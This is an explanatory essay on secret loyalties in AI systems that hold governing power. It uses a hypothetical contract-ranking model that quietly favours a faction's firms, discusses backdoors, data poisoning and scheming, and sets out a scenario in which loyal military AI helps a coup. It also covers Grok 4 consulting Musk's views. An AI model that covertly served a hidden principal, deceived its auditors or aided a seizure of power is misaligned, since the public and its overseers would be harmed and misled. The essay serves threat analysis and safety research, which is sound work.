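# Secret loyalties and concealed allegiances in AI systems that hold governing power

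## What is a secret loyalty in an AI system?

A secret loyalty is an AI system's disposition to advance the interests of one particular person, organisation or state, where nobody has disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use the system, or to those bound by its decisions. Researchers call the favoured party the *principal*. Secret loyalties matter most in systems with governing power, meaning the ability to make, shape or carry out decisions that bind the public. A system that only advises the officials who formally decide can also have this power.

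Secret loyalty became a concern in its own right with *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to seize a state. The report compares a secretly loyal system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. The comparison is good except that a spymaster has to recruit agents one at a time, whereas a whole workforce of AI systems can descend from a few compromised ones, as the report points out. Lamerton and Roger later built small models with such a loyalty, and their paper, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), credits the report with identifying it as a separate threat that needs its own technical work.

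The running example here is an AI system that a government uses to rank bids for public contracts, such as road repairs, school meals and hospital software. The system scores each bid on price, quality and delivery and gives officials a ranked list, which they usually follow. When one bid is plainly the best, the system ranks it first. But when two bids are nearly level and one comes from a firm tied to a certain political faction, it ranks that firm higher slightly more often than it should. The officials do not know about this bias. For now, the example leaves open whether anyone planted it.

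### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a bid document, into an output, such as a score with reasons. How it does this depends on its *weights*, often many billions of numbers that no person writes by hand. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that developers of conventional software write explicit instructions, so a reviewer who suspects favouritism can look for the line of code responsible. Large AI models learn patterns from data instead, so there is no such line to find.

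The learning happens in stages. In *pretraining*, the developer gradually adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. This gives the model broad knowledge but does little to shape how it uses that knowledge. In *post-training*, the developer adjusts the same weights further with smaller, mostly private collections of data, such as worked examples of good answers or people's ratings of the model's own answers. Much of the manner that users recognise in a model, including what it refuses to do, comes from this stage.

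Whoever deploys the model can also place a *system prompt*, a standing text, in front of every conversation. The ministry's would set out the scoring criteria. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, and anyone with access to it can read it, whereas someone who opens the file of weights sees only numbers. A tilt towards the faction's firms could therefore enter through the training data or the prompt, but only a tilt in the prompt would appear as words in the deployed system.

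### Reliable for whom?

People in the field usually ask whether a system is *aligned*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests, including those of developers and deployers, rather than unintended and undesirable goals. The paper adds that there is still no clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

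Those two descriptions are compatible only if the developers intend something the rest of us would accept. It is better to ask separately whether the system reliably pursues its objective and whose objective it is. The first question is largely a matter of engineering, and Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has solved it. Solving it would not settle the second. Davidson and colleagues point out in their introduction that if people learn to align AI, they could align it to one person or a few people rather than to the good of society.

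Suppose that someone in the faction did arrange the tilt in the bid-ranking system. For that person, the system works well. It reliably favours the faction's preferred bid when the contest is close, and never when the bid is hopeless, since that would attract attention. The system is good at pursuing its objective, but the objective is the faction's rather than the ministry's. If the ministry checked only whether the rankings were sensible, it would find that most of them were.

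Lawyers have dealt with the second question for a long time, since it arises whenever one person acts on behalf of another. *Principal* is their word: the agent acts for the principal and owes the principal a duty of loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a rule that could have been written with close bids in mind. An agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities in the principal's instructions to benefit itself or a third party, unless the principal consents. Two bids that the criteria cannot separate are exactly such a gap. (The word has shifted a little on the way into AI research. In law the principal is ordinarily the client, here the ministry. In the writing on secret loyalties it is the party whose interests the system really advances, here the faction.)

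In *AI loyalty* (2020), Reiner and colleagues applied the same thinking to consumer products. They observed that we assume a doctor or financial adviser acts in our interest, but nothing requires an AI system to do so. They proposed calling a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts users first. This standard is sensible for a shopping assistant but works badly in government, where the user is an official whose interests are not the same as the public's.

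The two questions also affect each other. Anyone who wants to plant a loyalty has to solve their own version of the alignment problem, because the model must acquire the intended goal and no other. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, imagines an attacker who wants a model to behave normally on 99% of requests but lean towards North Korea's framing on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. Training might instead produce a model that supports authoritarian regimes generally, which would expose the loyalty. Banerjee doubts that this difficulty will protect anyone for long, and cites Lamerton and Roger's models, which behaved as intended. If that is right, progress on the first question makes the second more urgent, because a technique that makes models pursue intended goals more reliably also works for attackers.

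### The definition and its two dimensions

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton, Draganov and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition: a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody discloses this to operators, auditors, users or other affected parties during regular operations. The actor could be a state, a corporation, an executive at an AI company, or any other identifiable party with the means and motive to compromise a model.

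A definition of secret loyalty should specify whom the loyalty is hidden from. The abstract of the group's conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, names only operators, auditors and users. Banerjee's definition requires concealment from other legitimate actors, including the AI's developer. These differences hardly matter for a chatbot, but they do for a government. Suppose the minister ordered the AI to favor certain bidders for contracts. The operator would know, but the firms that lose the contracts and the taxpayers who fund them would not. A definition that covers only concealment from operators and users could miss this case, so it must also cover concealment from the governed.

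"Loyalty" may also seem too human a word for a file of numbers. A reader of Banerjee's essay objected that language models lack the continuity that people have, which makes the concept hard to apply to them. Lamerton and Roger have a definition that avoids the difficulty, at least for narrow cases. Call the principal A and the activation condition *c*; the condition is whatever circumstance brings the loyalty into play. Compare the suspect model with a baseline model that never had the special training. A loyalty is then a measurable shift in probabilities:

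P(output favours A, given *c*) is higher in the suspect model than in the baseline, and without *c* the two models behave alike.

They add that the loyalty must be in place before deployment, be concealed well enough that the model does not reveal it, and do harm when active. In their own models, A was a particular politician, and *c* was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help that politician. The models encouraged the user to act in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 1% when a different politician took A's place. This definition does not require the model to have an inner sense of allegiance. In the procurement example, *c* is a near-tie that involves one of the faction's firms, and the loyalty is the extra probability that the firm wins it. Measuring that extra probability requires a baseline, such as the original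 model that researchers still have after training a disloyal one. A ministry that buys a finished system generally has no such baseline.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. *Activation breadth* describes when the loyalty operates. A narrow loyalty needs a specific password or signal, while a broad one has the model assess every interaction for an opportunity. *Action breadth* describes what the model does once the loyalty is active, from one pre-specified action to whatever it judges best for the principal. The bid-ranking system could have any combination of narrow or broad activation and narrow or broad action.

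When the trigger and the behavior are both narrow, the system might add a fixed number of points to any bid whose document contains a certain phrase, and never do anything else unusual. Banerjee and Aarne describe a military equivalent, in which an autonomous drone works normally until it detects a particular visual marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage the target.

A secret loyalty can have a narrow trigger but allow a broad range of actions. For example, a system might rank bids honestly for years until a password appears in its instructions. After that, it does whatever helps the firm tied to the faction it secretly serves. In one tender it might give extra weight to delivery times because that firm is fast, and in the next it might find a fault in a rival's paperwork.

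The running example combines broad activation with narrow action. The system looks for a faction firm in every tender, but all it does is break near-ties in that firm's favour. Lamerton and Roger's summary of their work describes roughly similar models, with a predefined behaviour but more flexibility about when to act than a fixed trigger allows.

When both are broad, the faction's interests can affect the system's work on any task. If an official requests a draft tender, the system writes requirements that the faction's firms already meet. If an official wants a summary of complaints against those firms, the system leaves out the worst one. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a goal of this kind, which includes "advance person X's interests" and passing the loyalty on to other AI systems. The model would pursue this goal all the time,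 without needing a password. As of May 2026, Kwon and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether current methods could produce the broader kinds of loyalty, which are also the kinds that worry Banerjee most.

### Backdoors, bias and open allegiance

A case that is narrow on both dimensions looks just like a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Writers disagree about whether it counts as a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues exclude it because they define a secret loyalty as a system that reliably and flexibly optimises for its true controllers' interests, and a few pre-selected abnormal behaviours do not meet that definition. Kwon and colleagues include it as one end of a range.

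*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Kwon, 2026) explains the difference most clearly. Someone who plants a standard backdoor specifies both the trigger and the behaviour, such as writing insecure code when the prompt mentions the year 2026. With a full secret loyalty, the attacker specifies only a goal, and the model works out when and how to act on it in each situation. This demands much more of the model, which has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of exposure and choose an action that fits. Banerjee and Aarne infer that the difference between the two depends more on the model's abilities than on the attacker's method. The same tampering with training data that gives today's model a crude bias might lead a more capable one to act strategically for the principal.

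"Backdoor" also refers to a mechanism, whereas "loyalty" refers to the principal who benefits. The model that writes insecure code in 2026 has a backdoor but no evident principal. The bid-ranker that adds points when it detects a secret phrase has both, so both terms seem to apply.

Ordinary political bias differs from secret loyalty in that the model favours a position rather than a principal. A model that leans towards low taxes, or towards one country's view of a border dispute, tends to do so whenever the subject comes up. Banerjee and Aarne therefore regard this as the least worrying kind of planted behaviour, since evaluators can expose it by prompting the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. Bias and loyalty are harder to tell apart when the position is also a faction's programme. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on hidden goals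 in AI, distinguishes them using the example of a principal who cares about animal welfare. An AI system that promotes animal welfare for its own sake also suits the principal, but the essay counts a system as loyal only if it does so because the principal wants it. In practice, the difference shows when the principal has a change of mind. If a faction dropped its low-tax programme, a biased system would go on arguing for low taxes, while a loyal one would stop.

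A *declared allegiance* may involve exactly the same behaviour as a secret one. If the procurement statute required the system to prefer the faction's firms in close calls, the losing bidders would still have good reason to object, but they would know about the preference and could challenge it in court or at an election. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes the two on this basis. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly deal with a loyalty that a developer documents in a model spec, the published description of how a model should behave, but a secret loyalty is designed to escape all three.

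*Singular loyalty* is independent of that distinction. Davidson and colleagues use the term for AI systems that obey one leader, or a small group, where human staff would also have had obligations to the law and the institution. It can be entirely public. In one of their scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the deployment goes ahead. In another, a military system learns to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict. Davidson and colleagues worry that such systems would remove a very old check on power, the reluctance of soldiers and civil servants to carry out illegal orders. A loyalty can also be secret without being singular, as with the bid-ranker, which obeys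 the tender rules except in close cases and takes orders from no one. It can be both, as with a military system that appears loyal to the constitution in tests but obeys one general.

### Planted or accidental

Before 2025, most worry about hidden goals in AI was about goals that nobody wanted. Training is indirect, so it might produce a model that has its own aims and conceals them from its overseers, which researchers call *scheming*. Davidson and colleagues describe secret loyalty as a close relative of scheming in which someone deliberately instils the deception. By this description, secret loyalty differs from scheming in both where the goal came from and what it is. The essay on schemer motivations separates these two differences in a grid, shown below with its examples.

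| | Loyalty to a principal | Some other goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Inserted** | A laboratory employee tampers with post-training data to create loyalty to that employee | An extremist poisons pretraining data to implant an ideology |
| **Accidental** | A badly designed reward leaves the model loyal to the company's chief executive | Training produces a drive for self-preservation |

Poisoning data means altering it so that a model trained on it acquires a behaviour its developer did not intend. The essay places most of the probability on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. If that is correct, it would explain why people tend to treat the two distinctions as one.

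Someone who deliberately inserts a goal needs access to the training process, may leave traces there, and risks losing their career and liberty, none of which applies when a goal arises by accident. A loyalty, whatever its origin, has a beneficiary with ordinary human interests. This rules out some of the stranger catastrophes that people imagine for AI, since the beneficiary generally wants to go on living in a recognisable world. The beneficiary can also help the system, as when a governing faction extends a loyal model's contract and chooses its auditors, whereas a model with a bizarre goal of its own would have to pursue it alone.

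The bottom-left cell is disputed because it is unclear whether a loyalty can arise without anyone planting it. Some existing models show a related bias. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies, and scored how favourably each answer treated the company. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers than on others. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (complete favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper think this understates the effect, because no usable model could come anywhere near 1. They leave open whether the companies intended the favouritism, produced it as a side effect of other choices, or had nothing to do with it.

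*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) makes it more plausible that a model could favour its maker without anyone having planted the loyalty. In its experiments, models that were told they were a different model came to prefer the company that went with the assigned identity. Those told they were Kingo, a fictional model, came to prefer its maker, Ramp AI, and no one can have planted that loyalty because Ramp AI is fictional too. The tendency is not universal, though. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models estimate the chance that language models would lead to human-level general AI by 2035, with a post tagged with one company's name or another's. Two GPT models gave OpenAI no advantage, and a Gemini model gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the tag was Google. So some favouritism towards makers probably arises by accident, and it depends a good deal on the model and the question.

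Whether the corporate results show a secret loyalty depends partly on how much one expects a loyalty to do. The essay on schemer motivations allows for three forms. A model may promote the principal's interests, it may work harder or drop its usual constraints when it believes a request comes from the principal, or it may only think too highly of the principal and trust the principal's word too readily. The corporate results fit the third form, which is the weakest.

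The larger disagreement is about intent. The definition in the *Research Agenda* requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally, which leaves the bottom-left cell empty. The same group's conference abstract omits this requirement. Both illustrate the idea with Grok 4, which consulted Elon Musk's views before giving some political answers, although xAI called that behaviour unintended. The essay on schemer motivations explicitly counts accidental loyalties and concludes that guarding the training data is not enough, so someone must also examine the finished model. It considers accidental loyalties less dangerous than planted ones because no power-seeker is ready to use them. But if they turn out to be common, someone who planted a loyalty can explain it away as an odd quirk.

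For AI in government, the wider usage, which includes accidental loyalties, is better. Suppose the bid-ranking system learned to favor the faction's firms from decades of past awards, made while the faction was in office and those firms won most of the work. Nobody planted the bias, but rival firms lose the same contracts they would have lost to a saboteur, and they are just as unable to find out why. Intent matters a great deal for blame and punishment, but much less for whether the public is living under an allegiance it does not know about. Someone who discovers an accidental loyalty can also choose to conceal it. The essay's guess is that "probably at least two" heads of AI laboratories would side with a model they found to be accidentally loyal to them. Similarly, an official in the faction who noticed the pattern in the awards and decided to say nothing would be keeping the loyalty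 secret without having installed it.

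## Where do AI systems hold governing power, and who could gain from their hidden loyalty?

The damage a biased bid-ranking system can do depends on what officials let it decide. AI systems can hold governing power at four levels. At the lowest, a system drafts documents and briefs the people who decide. At the second, it ranks or allocates, as when it puts bids in order. At the third, it adjudicates, and its rulings settle people's rights. At the highest, it commands force. Politicians and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate a system's level, so their announcements are weak evidence of what it can actually do.

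### From drafting to commanding

The heaviest documented use is at the bottom of the scale. Pentagon staff use commercial AI models through a portal called GenAI.mil, which had 1.5 million users in June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). By September it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and about half a million people counted as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). AI use is also common among other civil servants. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

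None of this formally delegates a decision. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to its approved tools on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, but only for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). The department also uses AI for classified work, and eleven days later it was preparing to move all of those workloads off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

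*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a pilot programme, launched in October 2026, that would have AI manage the department's classification processes, which a departmental memo blames for "dysfunction". Classifying a document is partly an exercise of governing power, because the label determines who may read it. A system loyal to one senior official could mark that official's embarrassing papers secret, and few people would be in a position to object. How much power the pilot gives the AI depends on how often a person checks the label before it takes effect.

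AI systems still had little actual authority in the most powerful roles when Davidson and colleagues surveyed their use in April 2025. Militaries then designed their AI systems exclusively to follow instructions, and human operators remained responsible for keeping within the law.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania comes closest to the running example. In January 2025, its government launched a chatbot, Diella, to help people use public services online. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the world's first AI minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

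Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree that appointed the cabinet did not list Diella. Instead, it made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real role in decisions, and Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". In August 2026, Rama's position was still that Diella would eventually help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, as IntelliNews reported in *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), but the government had not fully set out how.

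On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. He said everything in it goes through Diella, according to Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026). *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”* (2026), on the news site Albeu.com, reports that a second AI called Gjoni will take on a range of procurement processes. In an undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the country's economy minister is more cautious and gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement at all. The government has now announced something like ranking power, but it remains unclear whether either system can score a bid, or whether an official can overrule the score.

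Even if Diella's ministerial title is mostly publicity, it matters in practice whom such a system would serve. The state's information society agency, AKSHI, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, although IntelliNews notes that nobody has yet been indicted and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. If the accusations are true, people at the top of the agency that built Diella were already rigging tenders themselves, as the bid-ranker in the example does automatically.

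The same investigation shows why a loyal AI system that decides appeals would be valuable to someone rigging tenders. Prosecutors suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. An AI system loyal to the winning side would remove the risk of a successful appeal without violence, and would issue a written judgment supporting the result.

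### How advice becomes power

It is tempting to think that a system which only advises is safe, because an official can always say no. The bid-ranker shows why this is too optimistic. Suppose that *n* tenders a year are near-ties between a faction firm and one rival, that the tilt raises the firm's chance of first place by *d*, and that officials choose the top-ranked bid a fraction *f* of the time, whoever it belongs to. Otherwise they choose the other one. The number of contracts that the tilt moves is then

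*n* × *d* × (2*f* − 1).

With 100 near-ties a year and officials who follow the ranking 95% of the time, a tilt of 10 percentage points shifts nine contracts a year. (If officials ignored the ranking and tossed a coin, *f* would be one half and the tilt would have no effect.) The officials keep all the formal authority, but 90% of the tilt still gets through. Being more alert would not help them much, because they can catch a recommendation that looks bad, but in a near-tie either bid is defensible.

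Drafting gives similar power, though it is harder to measure. Congress oversees the Pentagon partly through reports that the Pentagon sends it. If an AI system writes the first draft, that draft determines which overspend gets a paragraph and which gets a footnote, and the officer who reviews it mostly sees what it includes. Banerjee and Aarne worry about intelligence analysts who rely on a system that consistently underestimates an adversary, and about policymakers whose briefings favor the adversary. Human advisers have always been able to slant their advice, but a corrupt adviser usually advises one minister, whereas a single model can brief thousands of officials who believe they are forming their views separately. When these officials find that they agree, they will take it as confirmation.

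A loyal system can also give some people better advice than others. Davidson and colleagues point out that it could help its principal as well as it can, hold back with everyone else, and mislead the principal's opponents about strategy. It could mislead them without saying anything false, by giving them a worse plan than it could have produced.

### Who could be the principal?

A would-be principal needs access, a motive, and some confidence that it could tolerate the consequences of exposure. Banerjee and Aarne tabulate these for four kinds of attacker: nation states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorists. However, an attacker may be working for somebody else. If a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer to tamper with a model, the engineer is the attacker and the foreign state is the principal.

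Foreign states have the most ways to plant a hidden loyalty. They can break into a developer's network, recruit its staff, compromise one of its suppliers, or put poisoned text on the public internet for future models to train on. Their motive grows as governments deploy more AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that if North Korea learned that AI agents were speeding up the US bureaucracy, it would have a strong incentive to backdoor them. Exposure would damage diplomatic relations and could lead to sanctions or retaliation, but these risks have not stopped states from sabotaging nuclear programmes and industrial control systems.

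Technical insiders who prepare training data or handle weights don't need to break in, because they already have hands-on access, and they attract less attention than their bosses. Banerjee and Aarne give ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as likely motives. Insiders who are caught face prosecution, but the law is not fully settled. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether it covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately had.

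Company executives are insiders who can also change the rules. They can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and pressure whoever conducts the internal review. They could gain influence over every institution that uses their model, but they risk losing the company and perhaps their freedom.

Heads of government seldom have direct access to a model, but they can appoint the people who do. If a state takes over AI development, its senior officials in effect become project leaders. The Albanian decree is a small example of this kind of formal control, but it is not evidence of a hidden loyalty. A popular head of government may be able to demand obedient systems openly, but has a reason to do so secretly when courts, legislators or voters could still punish the demand.

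Finally, a supplier can itself be a principal, as a company, without any individual plotting. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on the same day in August, Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Given the corporate favouritism that Finke and Casper measured, an official who asks Grok or ChatGPT to compare AI vendors might get a slightly slanted answer that nobody planned. The Pentagon's AI contracts are also large enough to reward a deliberate slant. Their potential value rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, according to figures that Banerjee and Aarne cite. But a supplier whose slant became public could lose the customer, and the Pentagon's plan to drop Anthropic from classified work suggests that even a large supplier is replaceable.

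Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals motivated by money, arguing that ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. This is probably right for a general-purpose chatbot, but it looks wrong for a system that awards contracts, where favouritism brings in money directly. In the AKSHI case, the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

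The two main reports disagree about which principal to fear most. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. In April 2025 they judged that it would be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because doing so took a great deal of technical work that other staff would see. They argue that once AI systems do the research, an executive with exclusive control of them could order a secret loyalty without telling any other person. The first disloyal generation could then build the next (a later section explains how), and outside auditors with weaker AI might never find out.

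Much of this disagreement arises because the two reports address different questions. Banerjee and Aarne mostly ask who will try to plant a hidden loyalty, and states regularly attempt this sort of thing. Davidson and colleagues ask who could end up in control of a country, and owning the laboratory helps a great deal with that. The case for worrying about executives also depends on AI having replaced most human researchers and on one project being well ahead of its auditors. Where neither is true, an executive still needs staff who will keep quiet, and a foreign state or a procurement official with ties to construction firms is the more realistic suspect.

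### From a security test to a coup

Davidson and colleagues illustrate their fear with a story in which military AI systems pass every security test and later carry out a coup. The table compares each step in the story with practice in late 2026.

| Step in the scenario | Existing practice or assumption? |
|---|---|
| In 2030 the US government puts frontier AI development under one authority, and the fictional Nathan Reeves leads it | Assumption. A congressional commission has called for such a project, but the Pentagon still uses models from competing companies |
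| Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him | Partly practice. AI already writes code at leading developers, but one person's sole control of the research is an assumption |
| Reeves has these systems make all later ones secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on | Assumption. Lamerton and Roger have built only narrow loyalties, in small models |
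| The new systems go through rigorous security testing, and no outside body finds the loyalty | Testing before deployment is practice. That every tester fails is an assumption |
| The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves | Assumption. The AI on GenAI.mil does office work |
| The President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, and Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House | Assumption |

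The area in the second row is changing fastest. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of the code Cherny contributed in December 2025, and Banerjee and Aarne note that many AI companies explicitly aim to automate AI research. The first row may matter less than it seems to. Davidson and colleagues observe that many separate defence contractors might all use the leading project's AI to design their weapons in order to stay competitive. In that case, a military could buy from a dozen firms and still get weapons that share the same hidden loyalty.

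The fifth row requires the most new hardware, but a coup may be possible without it. In another of the report's scenarios, the soldiers are still human, but most of them take advice from the same AI system. Some officers hack it so that it tells them all at once that a coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. A secretly loyal adviser could send the same message without being hacked. Small forces have seized states before when nobody resisted. Sixty soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Plotters with so few soldiers need the rest of the army to stay in barracks for a few hours, and an AI adviser that the whole army trusts could persuade the other troops to do so.

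## Have rulers, machines or AI models concealed an allegiance before?

Nobody has publicly exposed a planted loyalty in an AI system that holds governing power. But people have trusted a king, a company or a chatbot that was secretly favouring someone else. These older and smaller cases give some idea of how long a concealed allegiance can last and what ends it.

### Charles II and the Treaty of Dover

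In early 1670, Charles II of England was the head of a Protestant church and officially an ally of the Dutch Republic. The two countries had formed the Triple Alliance with Sweden two years earlier to contain Louis XIV of France. That May, at Dover, Charles's representatives signed a secret treaty with Louis that contradicted both positions. Its main provisions were a war to destroy the Dutch Republic as a European power and a public announcement by Charles that he was a Catholic (Hutton, 1986, *The Making of the Secret Treaty of Dover, 1668–1670*). Most English people had regarded Catholicism as their church's bitterest enemy for a hundred years, and Louis promised an army in case the announcement caused unrest (encyclopedia entry, *Dover, treaty of*).

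Charles took a lot of trouble to hide this. His go-between was his sister Henrietta, who lived at the French court. He sent her a cipher for their letters, and a family visit was the cover story for the last stage of the talks, according to the British Library's *Henrietta Anne, Duchess of Orléans, and the Secret Treaty of Dover (1670)*. Most of his ministers didn't know about the treaty. Charles then sent one of them, the Duke of Buckingham, to negotiate a second treaty with France, which included the war but left out the conversion. Buckingham was amazed at how smoothly the talks went. Five leading ministers signed this version in December 1670, and Charles could show it to anyone who asked about the French alliance.

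Louis gained a naval ally, and Charles gained a secret pension of £230,000 a year, which he hoped would make him less dependent on Parliament. England attacked the Dutch in 1672. But the pension didn't give Louis control over Charles, who never announced his conversion and, short of money, made peace in 1674, leaving Louis to fight on for another four years. Historians still disagree about what Charles wanted. The theories Hutton lists include an alliance with Europe's strongest state, freedom from Parliament and revenge on the Dutch. If freedom or revenge was the motive, Charles was using Louis at least as much as he was serving him.

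Rumours spread long before there was any proof. The journal of the House of Lords records that in January 1674 Charles told Parliament that people had "very strangely misrepresented" his French alliance. He offered to let a small committee of both Houses inspect the treaties, and promised that he was holding back no others. Onlookers noticed that his hand shook. The committee would presumably have seen Buckingham's treaty and been satisfied.

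A history of the war, printed in Paris in 1682, described the secret league, but Louis suppressed the book at the English ambassador's request. We know this from the title of a London pamphlet, *An account of the reasons which induced Charles II. King of England* (1689), published after Charles had died and his Catholic brother James had lost the throne. The historian Sir John Dalrymple published the treaty's contents in 1771, 101 years after the signing.

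### Crypto AG

For much of the twentieth century, Crypto AG, a Swiss company that presented itself as neutral, sold cipher machines to governments, which bought them to keep their diplomatic messages secret. More than 120 countries were customers. They included Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to the Washington Post investigation that SecureWorld quotes.

In 1951 Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, reached a "gentlemen's understanding" with William Friedman, a cryptographer acting for US intelligence, about control of the company's encryption machines (National Security Archive, 2020). When Hagelin retired in 1970, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the firm. It went on selling machines whose encryption its owners could break.

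Crypto AG did not sell weak machines to every customer. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), concludes that the firm had probably never supplied weak devices to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect what they bought and even influence the design. In effect, the customer's identity was the activation condition. A Swiss official who tested the ministry's own machine would have found it sound, but the test would not have shown whether the machine in Tehran was weak.

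The owners read the messages of allies and adversaries, who paid for the equipment. At its peak, the operation supplied roughly 90% of the BND's diplomatic intelligence reporting. Other states also benefited, since a weakness planted for one principal can serve anyone else who learns of it. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English account of the inquiry, describes an alliance of five European countries whose agencies exchanged the weakened algorithms.

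Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew from the autumn of 1993 who owned Crypto AG, and it set about breaking the encryption of the firm's machines for its own purposes. Federal police investigated the firm in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who the owners were. Within the intelligence service, only the successive heads and at most two other employees knew, and they kept the information from the country's political leaders. In 2017 the director of the successor agency learned more about the arrangement and declined a written note on what to do about it. Swissinfo reported that the defence minister learned of it in August 2019 and the rest of the government that autumn.

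The proof came from an internal history of the operation that the CIA wrote with German help some time after 2000. A copy went to the German side around 2005 and eventually reached journalists. *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020) told the story in The Washington Post on 11 February 2020, 50 years after the purchase and two years after the firm had closed.

The Swiss state had known Crypto AG's secret for years and profited from it, but the Swiss inquiry also learned that the federal government had itself bought insecure equipment from a different Swiss manufacturer. In November 2020 the broadcaster SRF named that manufacturer as Omnisec.

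### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has described the aim of its Grok chatbot as a "maximally truth-seeking" and politically neutral system. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days users found that, before answering some contested political questions, the model searched for what Musk had said about them.

MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with first documenting that the model consulted Musk's views. On one question about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the model's 64 citations concerned those views. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports reproducing the behaviour on the first attempt by asking which side the model supported and demanding a one-word answer. The model searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the conflict. The Decoder reported similar searches on abortion and the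 First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

If the behaviour benefited anyone, it was Musk, whose opinions gained weight in answers to people who had not asked for them. It is less clear that anyone was hiding it. xAI had not announced it, but users could read the searches in the running record of its reasoning that Grok 4 displays. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes one entry that includes a reason: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

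xAI's explanation was that nobody had intended this. Asked for an opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, and since it knew that xAI had made it, it looked up what xAI or Musk thought. The company changed the system prompt to require independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The explanation is plausible. The fictional Kingo model in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* showed that simply telling a model who made it can be enough to produce a preference for that maker.

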